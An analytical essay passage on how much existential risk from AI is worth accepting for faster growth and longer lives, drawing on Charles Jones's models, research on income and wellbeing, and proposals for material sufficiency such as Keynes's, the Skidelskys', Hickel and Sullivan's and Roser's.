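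The people who decide about AI may also accept more risk than most people would. The paper suggests that political leaders and the heads of AI companies are exceptionally willing to take existential risks, or may feel that competition forces them to. In slides from August 2025, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people. If so, they could sincerely believe that a gamble is good for everyone even though most people would refuse it.

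The consumption level at which the formula sets utility to zero matters as much as γ. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses bare subsistence, below which people die, and finds that almost no risk is acceptable once γ is above 1. If AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the paper finds that society should accept a risk of immediate extinction of up to 45% under log utility, 0.28% at a γ of 1.5 (misprinted in the text as 0.0028%), and about 0.001% at a γ of 2.

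The low figures assume that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which is implausible because it implies that a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, the highest acceptable risk under the same equations would be about 6% at a γ of 1.5 and 0.5% at a γ of 2, which is still cautious but not absurdly so.

Jones's formula has the opposite fault. At a γ of 2, it reaches zero at one seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and they do not generally think they would be better off dead. Log utility puts the zero at about $100 a year, which is more believable. No single curve with a γ of 2 can match both what Americans will pay for safety and the fact that poor people want to live. One solution is a γ that is low for the poor and rises with income. Surveys of how satisfied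 people are at different incomes provide a separate check on the curve's shape.

### Longer life does not run into the ceiling

So far AI has brought nothing but consumption. Jones's second model adds medicine. It replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch, and asks how large that risk can be before people should refuse the technology altogether. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. These are the highest acceptable risks:

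| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% for unlimited wealth at a γ of 2 is exactly half of the earlier 1 in 7, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of the benefit anyway and the gamble adds only the other half.

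Halving the death rate changes the answer far more than unlimited wealth does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and a 1% annual chance of dying brings the total to 2%. At that rate a life counts as 50 years, and halving the death rate raises this to about 67. People should then accept a risk of up to 25% for the medicine alone, whatever γ is. An extra year of healthy life at today's standard of living is worth 6, while extra consumption can never add more than 1 to any year when γ is 2. As Jones puts it in the slides, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". Extra years may also lose value, as in Bostrom's version with curvature applied to length of life, but much more slowly.

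By the same comparison, a five-year delay at today's death rate has to cut the risk of catastrophe by nearly four percentage points to make up for the deaths that AI would have prevented, whatever γ is. Lost consumption adds at most 1.6 points to the required cut when γ is 2, and less if lives become very long, because everyone then loses more in a catastrophe. In a society ten times richer, it adds at most 0.16 points, so the case for haste depends more on medicine as people get richer.

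That gives a reason to speed up medicine separately if possible. Jones's slides list focusing on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, as one way to reduce the risk. If a drug-discovery system could provide most of the extra years of life without a superintelligence, delaying superintelligence would mainly postpone extra consumption, the part of the benefit that levels off.

In this model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether there are medical gains. Without medical gains, lower discounting cuts the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7.1% to 3.1% at a γ of 2, as one would expect when there is a longer future to lose. With medical gains, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and all the additional people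 count.

Jones gives another example to show that this growth is not essential. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans, someone who doesn't discount at all should accept a 50% risk, which is far below 91% but still enormous. In both cases, Jones also assumes that refusing the technology now means never having it. Jones accepts that waiting for the risk to fall may be best, but leaves that option out of the model.

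### Spending on safety

A society can also give up consumption for safety by spending money to reduce risk. Jones's 2025 paper begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual GDP per person of $85,000.

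In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total. With a γ of 2 and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best level of spending averages 8.1%. In about a third of them, the best choice is to spend nothing, mostly because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

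These results seem inconsistent with the value of life they assume. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a single year's consumption. If all ten years of consumption are counted, the first dollar spent in the main case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

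This weakens the finding that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, but a case for spending remains. The return is proportional to the risk, so under Jones's other assumptions some spending is worthwhile once the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.5%. At 5%, the low end of the median estimates from AI researchers, the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth of safety. Giving modest weight to future generations, which Jones models by tripling the value at stake, would justify some spending even at a 1% risk.

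Wealth also shifts the balance toward safety faster when γ is high. At a γ of 2, a person ten times richer than today's average would value a year of life at 69 times their annual consumption, compared with 6 times for a person at today's average. The figure for the richer person would be 8.3 under log utility. So a rich society with a high γ should spend more of its income on safety and put less priority on getting richer quickly.

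### Who gets the wealth, and what it buys

All of these models use an average person, but a tenfold rise in average consumption could leave most people where they are. Suppose nine people in ten gain nothing and the tenth becomes 91 times richer. At a γ of 2, the average value of a year then rises only from 6 to 6.1, and a five-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces risk by at least 0.2 points, instead of 1.6. If the gains go mainly to poor people, delay does more harm. Someone on half the average US income who becomes ten times richer loses about twice as much from the delay as someone on the average income, and people in poor countries could lose far more. There is therefore less reason to hurry without a plan for sharing the wealth than with one.

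New kinds of goods could raise the ceiling. Houlden credits the economist Philip Trammell with the observation that unlimited wealth today buys a better life than unlimited wealth did a thousand years ago. Nathan Rothschild, one of the world's richest men, died in 1836 of an infection that antibiotics would probably cure now. Estimates of γ describe how much people value having more of the goods already on sale, so they may not capture the value of goods AI could invent. If new goods raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 at a γ of 2, a tenfold gain would bring the value of a year to 7.9, and the loss from a five-year delay would rise from 1.6 points to 3. This is probably the best argument against the view that falling returns make haste pointless.

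Counting future generations has the opposite effect, at least for consumption. If a catastrophe would destroy 400 years of life per living person instead of 40, the 1.6 points become 0.16. Population growth complicates this. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) supposes that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If each additional person counts equally, the acceptable risk rises from 30% in Jones's version to 52%. If the value of additional people falls as steeply as the value of consumption, the acceptable risk drops to 8%. Falling returns to population would therefore matter as much as falling returns to wealth, and there is even less agreement about them.

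### Is ten per cent growth realistic?

The measured effects of AI on the economy are still far below the 10% growth in Jones's models. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when the effect of the stock market boom is included. Most of the equipment is imported, so much of the spending adds nothing to US output. These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, whereas Jones's 10% is the growth AI would produce by raising productivity. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains so far "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find small effects on productivity, and think its recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread.

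They add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the small effect may reflect how slowly firms change more than what the technology can do. Furman expects a larger effect. In an interview reported by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, he predicts that US productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

The difference has a large effect on the price of delay. The table gives the fall in catastrophe risk, in percentage points, that makes up for starting the faster growth five years late, again over 40 years and counting only consumption:

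| Growth without AI | Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Under Furman's forecast, even someone with log utility loses little by waiting, so the choice of γ hardly matters. That choice matters most to people who expect AI to make the world enormously richer.

Jones has become more cautious about how fast the gains will come. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. An AI system might design a block of flats in a minute, but the concrete still has to set and an inspector still has to visit. Growth takes off only when machines can do nearly all of the remaining steps. According to a Princeton summary of Jones's work with the economist Christopher Tonetti, explosive growth may be delayed by about 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and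 AI optimists talk past each other*, writes that Jones and Tonetti's paper puts output only 4% higher by 2040, and that disagreement about these bottlenecks explains most of the gap between economists and AI researchers. A superintelligence that could also run the building site and do the inspection would remove the bottlenecks much sooner.

Weak links may slow the benefits without slowing the dangers. Jones points out that someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, for example by using an AI that is superhuman at software to hack a virology laboratory or the financial system. If that is right, the risk could already be high for years in which a delay would reduce consumption very little.

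## Whether wellbeing stops rising with income

Jones's curves start from what Americans will pay to avoid dying. Researchers can also ask people how their lives are going and compare the answers at different incomes. If the answers stopped improving above some income, that income would be an obvious definition of enough.

The surveys measure life evaluation and emotional wellbeing. Life evaluation is a person's overall judgement of their life, often on a ladder from 0 (the worst life possible for them) to 10 (the best). Emotional wellbeing is how people feel day to day, such as how much they smile or worry.

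### Easterlin's paradox

Easterlin (1974), in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?*, compared thirty surveys from nineteen countries, taken between 1946 and 1970. In every survey, the people with the highest status were happier on average than those with the lowest. But Easterlin was unsure whether rich countries were happier than poor ones, and Americans had not clearly become happier as their country grew richer. He suggested that growth raises people's aspirations along with their incomes. A nurse whose pay doubles along with everyone else's can buy twice as much, but may feel no better off compared with her neighbours.

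Easterlin and O'Connor (2025), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, estimate long-run trends in 54 countries over an average of 28 years, and in 96 countries over 14 years. Life evaluation did not rise significantly more in countries whose economies grew faster. Based on the data for the 54 countries, an extra percentage point of growth would take 1,000 years to raise average life evaluation by one point on a ten-point scale, compared with 500 years based on the data for the 96.

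Those figures sound worse for growth than they are, because income differences between people are also linked to only small differences in life evaluation. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) reports that, in a large survey, people in US households with incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 a year rated their lives 0.23 points higher on the ladder than those in households with $60,000 to $90,000. At that rate, a full point takes a 4.4-fold rise in income, which an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about 150 years to produce. Allowing for ordinary statistical error, the 1,000-year estimate could be as low as 200 years. So the trends suggest that growth does less for a country than a higher income seems to do for a person, but they don't show that growth does nothing.

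In the longer data set, rich countries' incomes doubled over 31 years while life satisfaction rose by about 0.06 points. In poorer countries, incomes rose 2.7-fold over 24 years and satisfaction rose by nearly 0.6 points. This difference suggests that wellbeing stops rising with income once countries are rich, but the shorter data set shows hardly any change in satisfaction in either group. Even in the longer data set, the poorer countries that grew fastest did not gain the most satisfaction, so something other than growth may have caused the improvement.

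Easterlin and O'Connor's main test leaves out the Eastern European countries whose surveys began near or after the bottom of the 1990s economic collapse. These countries had the fastest growth and the largest gains in satisfaction. Leaving them out is sensible because recovering from a slump makes people happier even if long-run growth does not. American happiness, for example, fell to its lowest recorded level in the 2007–09 recession and then improved. But the exclusion also removes the cases that most support the view that growth raises wellbeing.

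### A straight line on a bent scale

*Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) found that life evaluation kept rising with income even in rich countries. Some economists had accepted that money helps the poor but thought it stopped helping once a country reached somewhere between $8,000 and $25,000 a head. The paper used polls from 155 countries and plotted life evaluation against the logarithm of income, a scale on which every doubling takes up the same distance. The line was more than twice as steep above $15,000 a head as below it.

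They found the same within countries. In 61 of 98 countries, the line was steeper for households above $15,000 than for those below it. In a 2007 US poll of 1,014 people, the share who called themselves "very happy" rose from 35% of those earning under $10,000 to 83% of those earning $250,000 to $500,000. It was 100% above $500,000, but that group had only eight people.

A straight line on this scale still means that each extra dollar is worth much less to the rich. Wellbeing rises by the same amount when a household goes from $10,000 to $20,000 a year as when one goes from $100,000 to $200,000. The richer household needs ten times as much extra money for that rise, so each extra dollar does a tenth as much for it. Plotted against plain dollars, the same answers form a curve that rises steeply and then looks almost flat. Stevenson and Wolfers think many claims of satiation came from a quick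 look at such curves.

### A plateau among the least happy

Kahneman and Deaton found that Americans' daily feelings stopped improving at an income of about $75,000 a year, even when income was measured on a logarithmic scale, while their evaluation of their lives kept rising. The study used more than 450,000 responses from 2008 and 2009, and measured daily feelings with yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt happy, worried, sad or stressed the day before.

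Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no plateau. He used phone prompts at random times to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Across 1.7 million answers, reported wellbeing rose as steeply with the logarithm of income above $80,000 as below it. He pointed out that the yes-or-no questions in earlier studies could not record any improvement once someone had said yes. In those studies, well over 80% of answers from people on higher incomes were already the best possible.

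The two sides then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the phone data, looking separately at happier and less happy people within each income band. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income, where zero means no further gain:

| Place in the happiness ranking | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
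|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (very unhappy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Happiness plateaus with income only for the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Up to an income of $100,000, their happiness rises faster with income than that of happier people. Above that it barely rises, perhaps because money can't relieve miseries such as bereavement or clinical depression. For the happiest 30% or so, happiness rises faster above $100,000 than below. Kahneman and Deaton's questions had in effect measured unhappiness, so they found the unhappy group's plateau and wrongly attributed it to everyone.

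All these differences are small. Median happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Kahneman and Deaton estimate that a fourfold difference in income affects wellbeing about as much as whether it is a weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

On that slope, becoming ten times richer would add about four points. How much better this makes a year of life depends on the zero point, the score at which life is no better than being dead, which the surveys don't measure. For a person who scores 65, the extra four points make each year 6% better if the zero point is 0, and 27% better if it is 50. Both figures are far below the 80% that the family at the mountain pass needed for the dangerous road to be worth taking.

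*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* describes a German study and work on US time-use diaries, both of which found no link between income and daily happiness. The phone study has better measurements, but its participants volunteered, so they may not be typical.

### The very rich

Ordinary surveys provide little evidence about great wealth because they reach so few wealthy people. *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, notes that under 1% of the people in one major German survey had incomes above $120,000. Even in Killingsworth's phone study, only 1.2% of people had household incomes above $500,000.

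In *Money and Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) compared 33,269 working Americans with two wealthy groups from older studies, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. The smaller group came from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, and the larger consisted of millionaires from around the world (Knowledge at Wharton, *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*). Americans on low incomes rated their satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

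If wellbeing rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, it could produce the same gaps, so they don't show that the value of money picks up again at the top. If the low-income group earned about $25,000 a year and the middle group $75,000, a gap three times as wide would require income to rise another 27-fold, to about $2 million. That is more than someone with a few million dollars in savings is likely to earn and far less than a billionaire does. The comparison therefore can't show whether the line keeps rising or bends somewhere among the very rich.

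There are other reasons for caution. Researchers contacted 100 people on the list for the study published in 1985, and the 49 who replied may have been more contented than the rest. In the 2018 published version of their work on millionaires, Donnelly and colleagues found that people with more than about $8 million to $10 million were only modestly happier than those with $1 million or $2 million. People who had earned their fortunes were also somewhat happier than those who had inherited them, which suggests that some of the satisfaction comes from success.

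### Is it the money?

A cheerful person may find it easier to get promoted, and good health can improve both mood and pay. Killingsworth found that most of the link between income and wellbeing remained after adjusting for age, sex, marriage and education, but those adjustments don't account for differences in temperament. Lotteries and experiments that give people cash provide better evidence of whether money itself improves wellbeing, since chance determines who gets it.

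In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners and found them not significantly happier than 22 other people. The study was far too small to detect a modest effect, though it became famous as proof that people get used to anything. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini later surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less, with no sign that the gain faded. The effects on happiness and mental health were clearly smaller. This matches the surveys, in which income correlates more strongly with how people judge their lives than with how they feel.

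Cash gifts also show that money helps the poor more. In an experiment reported by Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn in 2022, 200 people in seven countries each received $10,000. Over the following six months, they were happier than people who received nothing. Recipients in poorer countries gained three times as much happiness as those in richer ones, though the benefit was still detectable at household incomes up to $123,000. A review of 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries found a small average improvement in wellbeing, usually measured a year or more later.

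These results make it hard to believe that temperament explains the whole link between income and wellbeing. However, none of them involves great wealth, and a windfall for a few people is different from growth that makes everyone richer.

### Getting used to it, and keeping up

Habituation helps to explain why a raise might do more for one person than growth does for a country. Kahneman and Deaton note that the pleasure of a raise tends to be brief, so a lasting difference in income matters less than people expect. In a US experiment that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, stress fell at first, but the improvement faded after the first year. The Swedish lottery winners kept their gain in life satisfaction, so habituation seems to be partial, and stronger for feelings than for judgements about life.

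Wellbeing can also depend on how a person's income compares with other people's. *Income and Well-Being* (Yu and Chen, 2016), a study of 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties, concludes that higher absolute and relative income both reduce negative emotion, but only higher relative income increases positive emotion. In Kenya, an experiment that gave some people cash lowered the life satisfaction of neighbours who got nothing, but a later, much larger experiment found no such harm.

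If much of income's effect on wellbeing comes from comparison with others, the case for a fast transition is weaker. Making everyone ten times richer would then improve each person's life less than if that person alone became ten times richer, so less would be lost by delay. Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* argues that the Easterlin paradox deserves to be taken seriously for this kind of question, despite doubts about it. A transition that enriched only some people could even leave the rest feeling worse off than before.

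Comparison with others matters less for material goods that work equally well whatever the neighbours have. Malaria treatment, for example, is as effective for a child in a village where everyone can afford it as in one where few can.

### Which side of 1?

If survey answers measured utility directly, a straight-line relationship between those answers and the logarithm of income would mean that γ is exactly 1. This is the highest value of γ at which the benefits of wealth have no upper limit.

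Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell made the best-known survey-based estimate in 2008, using data on happiness and life satisfaction from more than 50 countries. They found a γ of about 1.26, so the line bends slightly.

Another method estimates γ from income tax rates. Suppose a government wants every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. If γ is 1, it should take the same percentage of income from everyone, and if γ is higher, it should take a larger percentage from the rich. David Evans applied this reasoning to tax rates in 20 rich countries in 2005 and found an average γ of about 1.4. But the method assumes that lawmakers want taxpayers to give up equal utility, when they may only be taxing people who can't easily avoid it.

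Estimates of γ based on choices about work and risk vary more widely. Raj Chetty calculated in 2006, from studies of how people change their working hours when their pay changes, that γ is about 1 and rarely above 2. Robert Barsky and colleagues asked thousands of older Americans about an imaginary new job that was equally likely to double their income for life or cut it. About two-thirds refused even when the possible cut was a fifth, which implies a γ above 3.76. Some may have refused because they disliked the thought of changing jobs.

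Most of these estimates are above 1, so there is probably a ceiling, but it could be very distant. In the formula behind Jones's curves, if γ is 2, ten times today's consumption brings nine-tenths of all the benefit that wealth can ever bring. If γ is 1.26, reaching that share takes about 7,000 times today's consumption. At a γ of 1.26, a five-year delay to a tenfold gain in consumption would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 2.8 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 1.6 at a γ of 2 and 3.5 at a γ of 1, where there is no ceiling. For any wealth that people now alive are likely to see, a γ of 1.26 is therefore much closer to having no ceiling than a low one.

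The survey estimate also assumes that the step from 7 to 8 on the ladder is as large a real improvement as the step from 3 to 4. If the upper steps are smaller, γ is higher than the survey estimate, and the same straight line could be consistent with a γ of 2. Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that inferring diminishing value from these answers requires such an assumption. No survey can test it, because respondents can answer only by choosing a step on the ladder.

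### Where a threshold could come from

The ladder scale also stops at 10. The average American in Kahneman and Deaton's data rated their life at 6.76. If ratings kept rising with income at the rate seen between the upper income groups, someone 120 times richer would reach 10 and could not give a higher rating however much their life improved. A plateau at that point would reflect the limit of the questionnaire. People might also raise their standard for each rung as they learned of better lives, and so report no progress while their own lives got better.

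There is no good evidence that more money stops helping people on average at any income researchers have studied. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* agrees with Killingsworth on this, but describes an analysis of worldwide Gallup data in which Andrew Jebb and colleagues did find a plateau. Killingsworth points out that this analysis used yes-or-no questions about daily feelings, which could explain why its measures of those feelings levelled off at about $75,000. Those questions can't explain its plateau for life evaluation, which came at higher incomes, but Stevenson and Wolfers found no such plateau in data from the same poll.

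The plateau among the least happy is better evidence for a threshold, though a limited one. For Americans, a household income of around $100,000 seems enough to remove most of the misery that money can remove. Above that, a better treatment for depression would probably help the unhappiest people more than a higher income would.

"Enough" could also mean the income above which extra money adds very little, but the surveys don't show where to set that cutoff. Based on the slope in the phone data, another $1,000 a year adds about 0.17 points on a 100-point wellbeing scale for a household on $10,000, and 0.018 for one on $100,000. The threshold is about $180,000 if "enough" means that the next $1,000 adds less than a hundredth of a point, and $1.8 million if it means less than a thousandth. Choosing between them is a judgement about what else the money, or the time spent getting it, could achieve.

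Life in a world where everyone is rich could differ from a rich person's life today. Billionaires can easily afford to hire other people and buy the best stretch of coast, and they are far richer than almost everyone they meet. Nobody could have those advantages if everyone had a billion dollars, so the wellbeing of today's billionaires may overstate what everyone would gain from such wealth. It could also leave out some benefits, since that world might have a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which no billionaire can buy today.

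## Proposed levels of material sufficiency and how far the world is from them

Surveys of wellbeing don't show where "enough" begins, so anyone who proposes a level has to say what the resources are for. Some researchers think the world already uses more than twice the energy needed to give everyone a decent life, while others think the world economy has to grow at least fivefold. If the world already produces enough, a fast transition has to be justified by something other than material need, such as medicine, but if the economy does have to grow that much, AI that speeds up growth could end most poverty decades sooner.

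### Keynes's hundred years

Early in the Great Depression, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930) predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Keynes thought this growth would nearly end the struggle for subsistence, provided there were no important wars or increase in population. People would then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

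Keynes separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth. But he thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would rather spend their energy on something other than earning.

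His forecast of living standards has held up well, although the Second World War broke one of his conditions and the world's population has quadrupled. If US income per person had grown at its average pace since 1870, it would have risen about sixfold since 1930. Historical estimates suggest that British income per person rose between fourfold and fivefold.

The fifteen-hour week will not arrive by 2030, but Crafts (2022), in *The 15-Hour Week*, finds that British people have gained more free time than Keynes would have expected. Between 1931 and 2011, expected lifetime hours of leisure and housework rose by 58%, mainly because people lived longer and spent far more years in retirement. According to AIER, an American economic research institute, Crafts's figures show that work fell from 37.3% of lifetime waking hours in 1931 to 20.3% in 2011. Assuming sixteen waking hours a day, that is a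 fall from about 42 hours of work a week to 23, averaged over adult life, including retirement. Having to save for retirement is one reason people can't work fifteen hours a week before it.

Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, blames inequality for the long working week, because the typical family's income has risen much more slowly than the average. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* likewise argues that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. But inequality can't be the whole explanation. A lawyer who earns four times the average hourly wage could make an average full-time income in about ten hours a week, yet few lawyers choose to work so little.

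Keynes also worried about the speed of change. He thought part of the unemployment of 1930 came from technical efficiency rising faster than the economy could find new uses for labour, and he dreaded asking ordinary people to give up, within a few decades, habits bred into them over countless generations. He made an exception to his idea of enough, because he thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. A comfortable Briton could therefore want no more for herself and still want rapid growth in Ethiopia.

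### Seven basic goods

In *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky and his son Edward, a philosopher, argue that the wealth Keynes predicted should serve seven basic goods: health, security, respect, personality, harmony with nature, friendship and leisure. By personality they mean the freedom to form and follow one's own plan of life. A good belongs on the list only if people in every culture recognise it and value it for its own sake, it cannot be reduced to another good, and people suffer serious harm without it. By their standard, someone who has the means to enjoy all seven has enough.

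The list doesn't translate into one income for every country. A pensioner who can rely on a public health service needs much less money to be secure than one who has to pay for her own operations. The Skidelskys would move rich countries towards the basic goods with a basic income, a progressive tax on spending and limits on advertising.

In *How Much Is Enough?*, Robert and Edward Skidelsky argue that Britons had no more of the basic goods, such as health, security and leisure, in 2012 than in 1974, even though average income had roughly doubled. The claim is hard to accept for health, because life expectancy in Britain rose by about eight years over the period, but it is more plausible for leisure and job security.

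Liberals object instead that governments have no right to decide how people should live. A woman who would rather build a company than see her friends may know perfectly well what she wants. The Skidelskys reply that a government which tries to stay neutral leaves advertisers and the owners of capital to shape what people want.

### Enough, and too much

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that equality has no importance of its own. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but only forty are available. If everyone received an equal share of four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. For Frankfurt, a person has enough money when it is reasonable for her to be content with what she has. She might still be glad of more,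 but getting it would not be among her serious concerns.

Paula Casal replied in 2007 that Frankfurt was right that it matters a great deal whether people have enough, but wrong that inequality stops mattering once they do. Suppose a town receives a windfall when everyone in it already has enough, but Ann has just enough and Bob has a hundred times as much. Frankfurt's principle gives no reason to favor Ann, yet most people would think she has the better claim to the windfall.

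If the threshold for sufficiency is low, people just above it have no special claim to more, however rich others become. A government that tries to get as many people as possible over a high threshold may neglect the poorest, because helping someone who is nearly there costs less. A sufficiency principle therefore also needs a rule for choosing whom to help among people who don't have enough.

In her 2024 book *Limitarianism*, Ingrid Robeyns also proposes an upper limit. She suggests that a country like the Netherlands should arrange its institutions so that nobody has more than about ten million euros, and that individuals should aim to keep no more than about one million. One of her reasons is that the surplus could meet other people's urgent needs. Another is that great fortunes buy political influence, which would remain a problem even if nobody were poor. A common objection is that a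 hard limit would remove the incentive to build anything that might earn more, although people with ten million euros often work for other reasons.

These disagreements would matter more after a successful transition to advanced AI. If everyone were comfortable and the owners of AI companies were a million times richer, the distribution would not be objectionable in itself under Frankfurt's principle. Casal could still object that everyone else should have received a larger share, and Robeyns could object that the owners would be able to buy elections.

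### The energy for a decent life

Some researchers add up the physical resources a decent life requires, rather than the money. In 2020 Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues listed the necessary goods and services, then estimated the energy needed to make and run each one with the most efficient technology available. They found that about 15 gigajoules per person a year would be enough, roughly the energy in 450 litres of petrol. At that level, the whole world could live decently in 2050 on about as much energy as it used in the 1960s, when its population was a third as large.

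Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, use a 2022 update of those figures. The standard includes 60 square metres of housing for a family of four, a fridge-freezer, a cooker, 50 litres of water a day per person, a phone for everyone over ten and a laptop for each household. It also includes schools, hospitals and between 4,900 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. They estimate that more than 80% of people lack at least one part of this. The table shows what it would take to provide the standard for 8.5 billion people in 2050:

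| Resource and assumptions | Per person, per year | World total | Share of world use in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, most efficient technology | 14.7 gigajoules | 125 exajoules | 30% |
| Energy, good technology already in wide use | 21.5 gigajoules | 183 exajoules | 44% |
| Materials, large changes in diet, housing and transport | 3.27 tonnes | 28 billion tonnes | 29% |
| Materials, smaller changes | 4.74 tonnes | 40 billion tonnes | 42% |

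The lower figure for materials assumes that people eat vegetarian diets, more of them live in blocks of flats, and about half of car travel moves to public transport. People in advanced economies now use an average of about 154 gigajoules each, ten times the lower energy estimate.

Hickel and Sullivan call the standard a floor, and expect people to use the remaining resources for science, public luxuries and further consumption. Allowing as much inequality as the public considers fair would add 40% to the totals. They also say existing capacity could provide everyone with three times the standard. This is true with the most efficient technology, which would need 375 of the 418 exajoules the world used in 2019, but not with the technology now in wide use, which would need about 549.

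These estimates are good evidence that the planet can physically support a decent life for everyone. They are weaker evidence that the economy could supply one without growing, because an economy needs more than energy and materials. For instance, the standard specifies 200 square metres of hospital floor for each bed, but a ward also needs trained nurses, and redirecting electricity from casinos to hospitals would not supply them.

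### Thirty dollars a day

Max Roser reaches a very different answer by starting from what rich countries regard as poverty. Our World in Data's *How much economic growth is necessary to reduce global poverty substantially?* (2021) sets the poverty line at $30 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. At the time, 85% of the world's people lived below that line, compared with 14% in Denmark. Roser therefore asks how large the world economy would have to be for every country to match Denmark's average income and low inequality.

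Average income was about $55 a day in Denmark and $3.30 in Ethiopia, so Ethiopia's would have to rise nearly 17-fold to match Denmark's. Average incomes in countries richer than Denmark would fall to its level. Allowing for a 44% rise in world population by 2100, Roser finds that the world economy would have to be 5.1 times as large as in 2017. He calls this a minimum, since rich countries' economies are unlikely to shrink and few countries are as equal as Denmark. If every country's average income instead grew by at least 2% a year, and poorer countries grew fast enough to reach Denmark's level by 2100, the world economy would be 7.2 times as large.

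Even perfect equality would not remove the need for growth at this line. The average income in the world was about $16 a day, so giving everyone exactly $30 would take an economy nearly twice as large, or 2.7 times as large after population growth. The same calculation gives very different results for other levels of income:

| Daily income for everyone, perfectly equal | Size of world economy needed (2017 = 1) |
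|---|---|
| $1.90, the extreme poverty line at the time | 0.2 |
| $10 | 0.9 |
| $30, a poverty line for rich countries | 2.7 |
| $55, the Danish average | 5.0 |
| $211, where the median German in a survey said riches begin | 19 |

Divided equally, the world's 2017 output could give everyone in 2100 about $11 a day. Anyone who thinks $11 is enough can therefore argue that the world needs only redistribution, not growth. But the redistribution would be drastic. Even if the population did not grow, equal shares would be $16 a day, which would cut the average Dane's income by about 70%.

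### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between Hickel and Sullivan's view and Roser's comes from how high they set the line for material sufficiency. A family with a laptop, a fridge and a small flat could meet the decent-living standard and still count as poor in Copenhagen.

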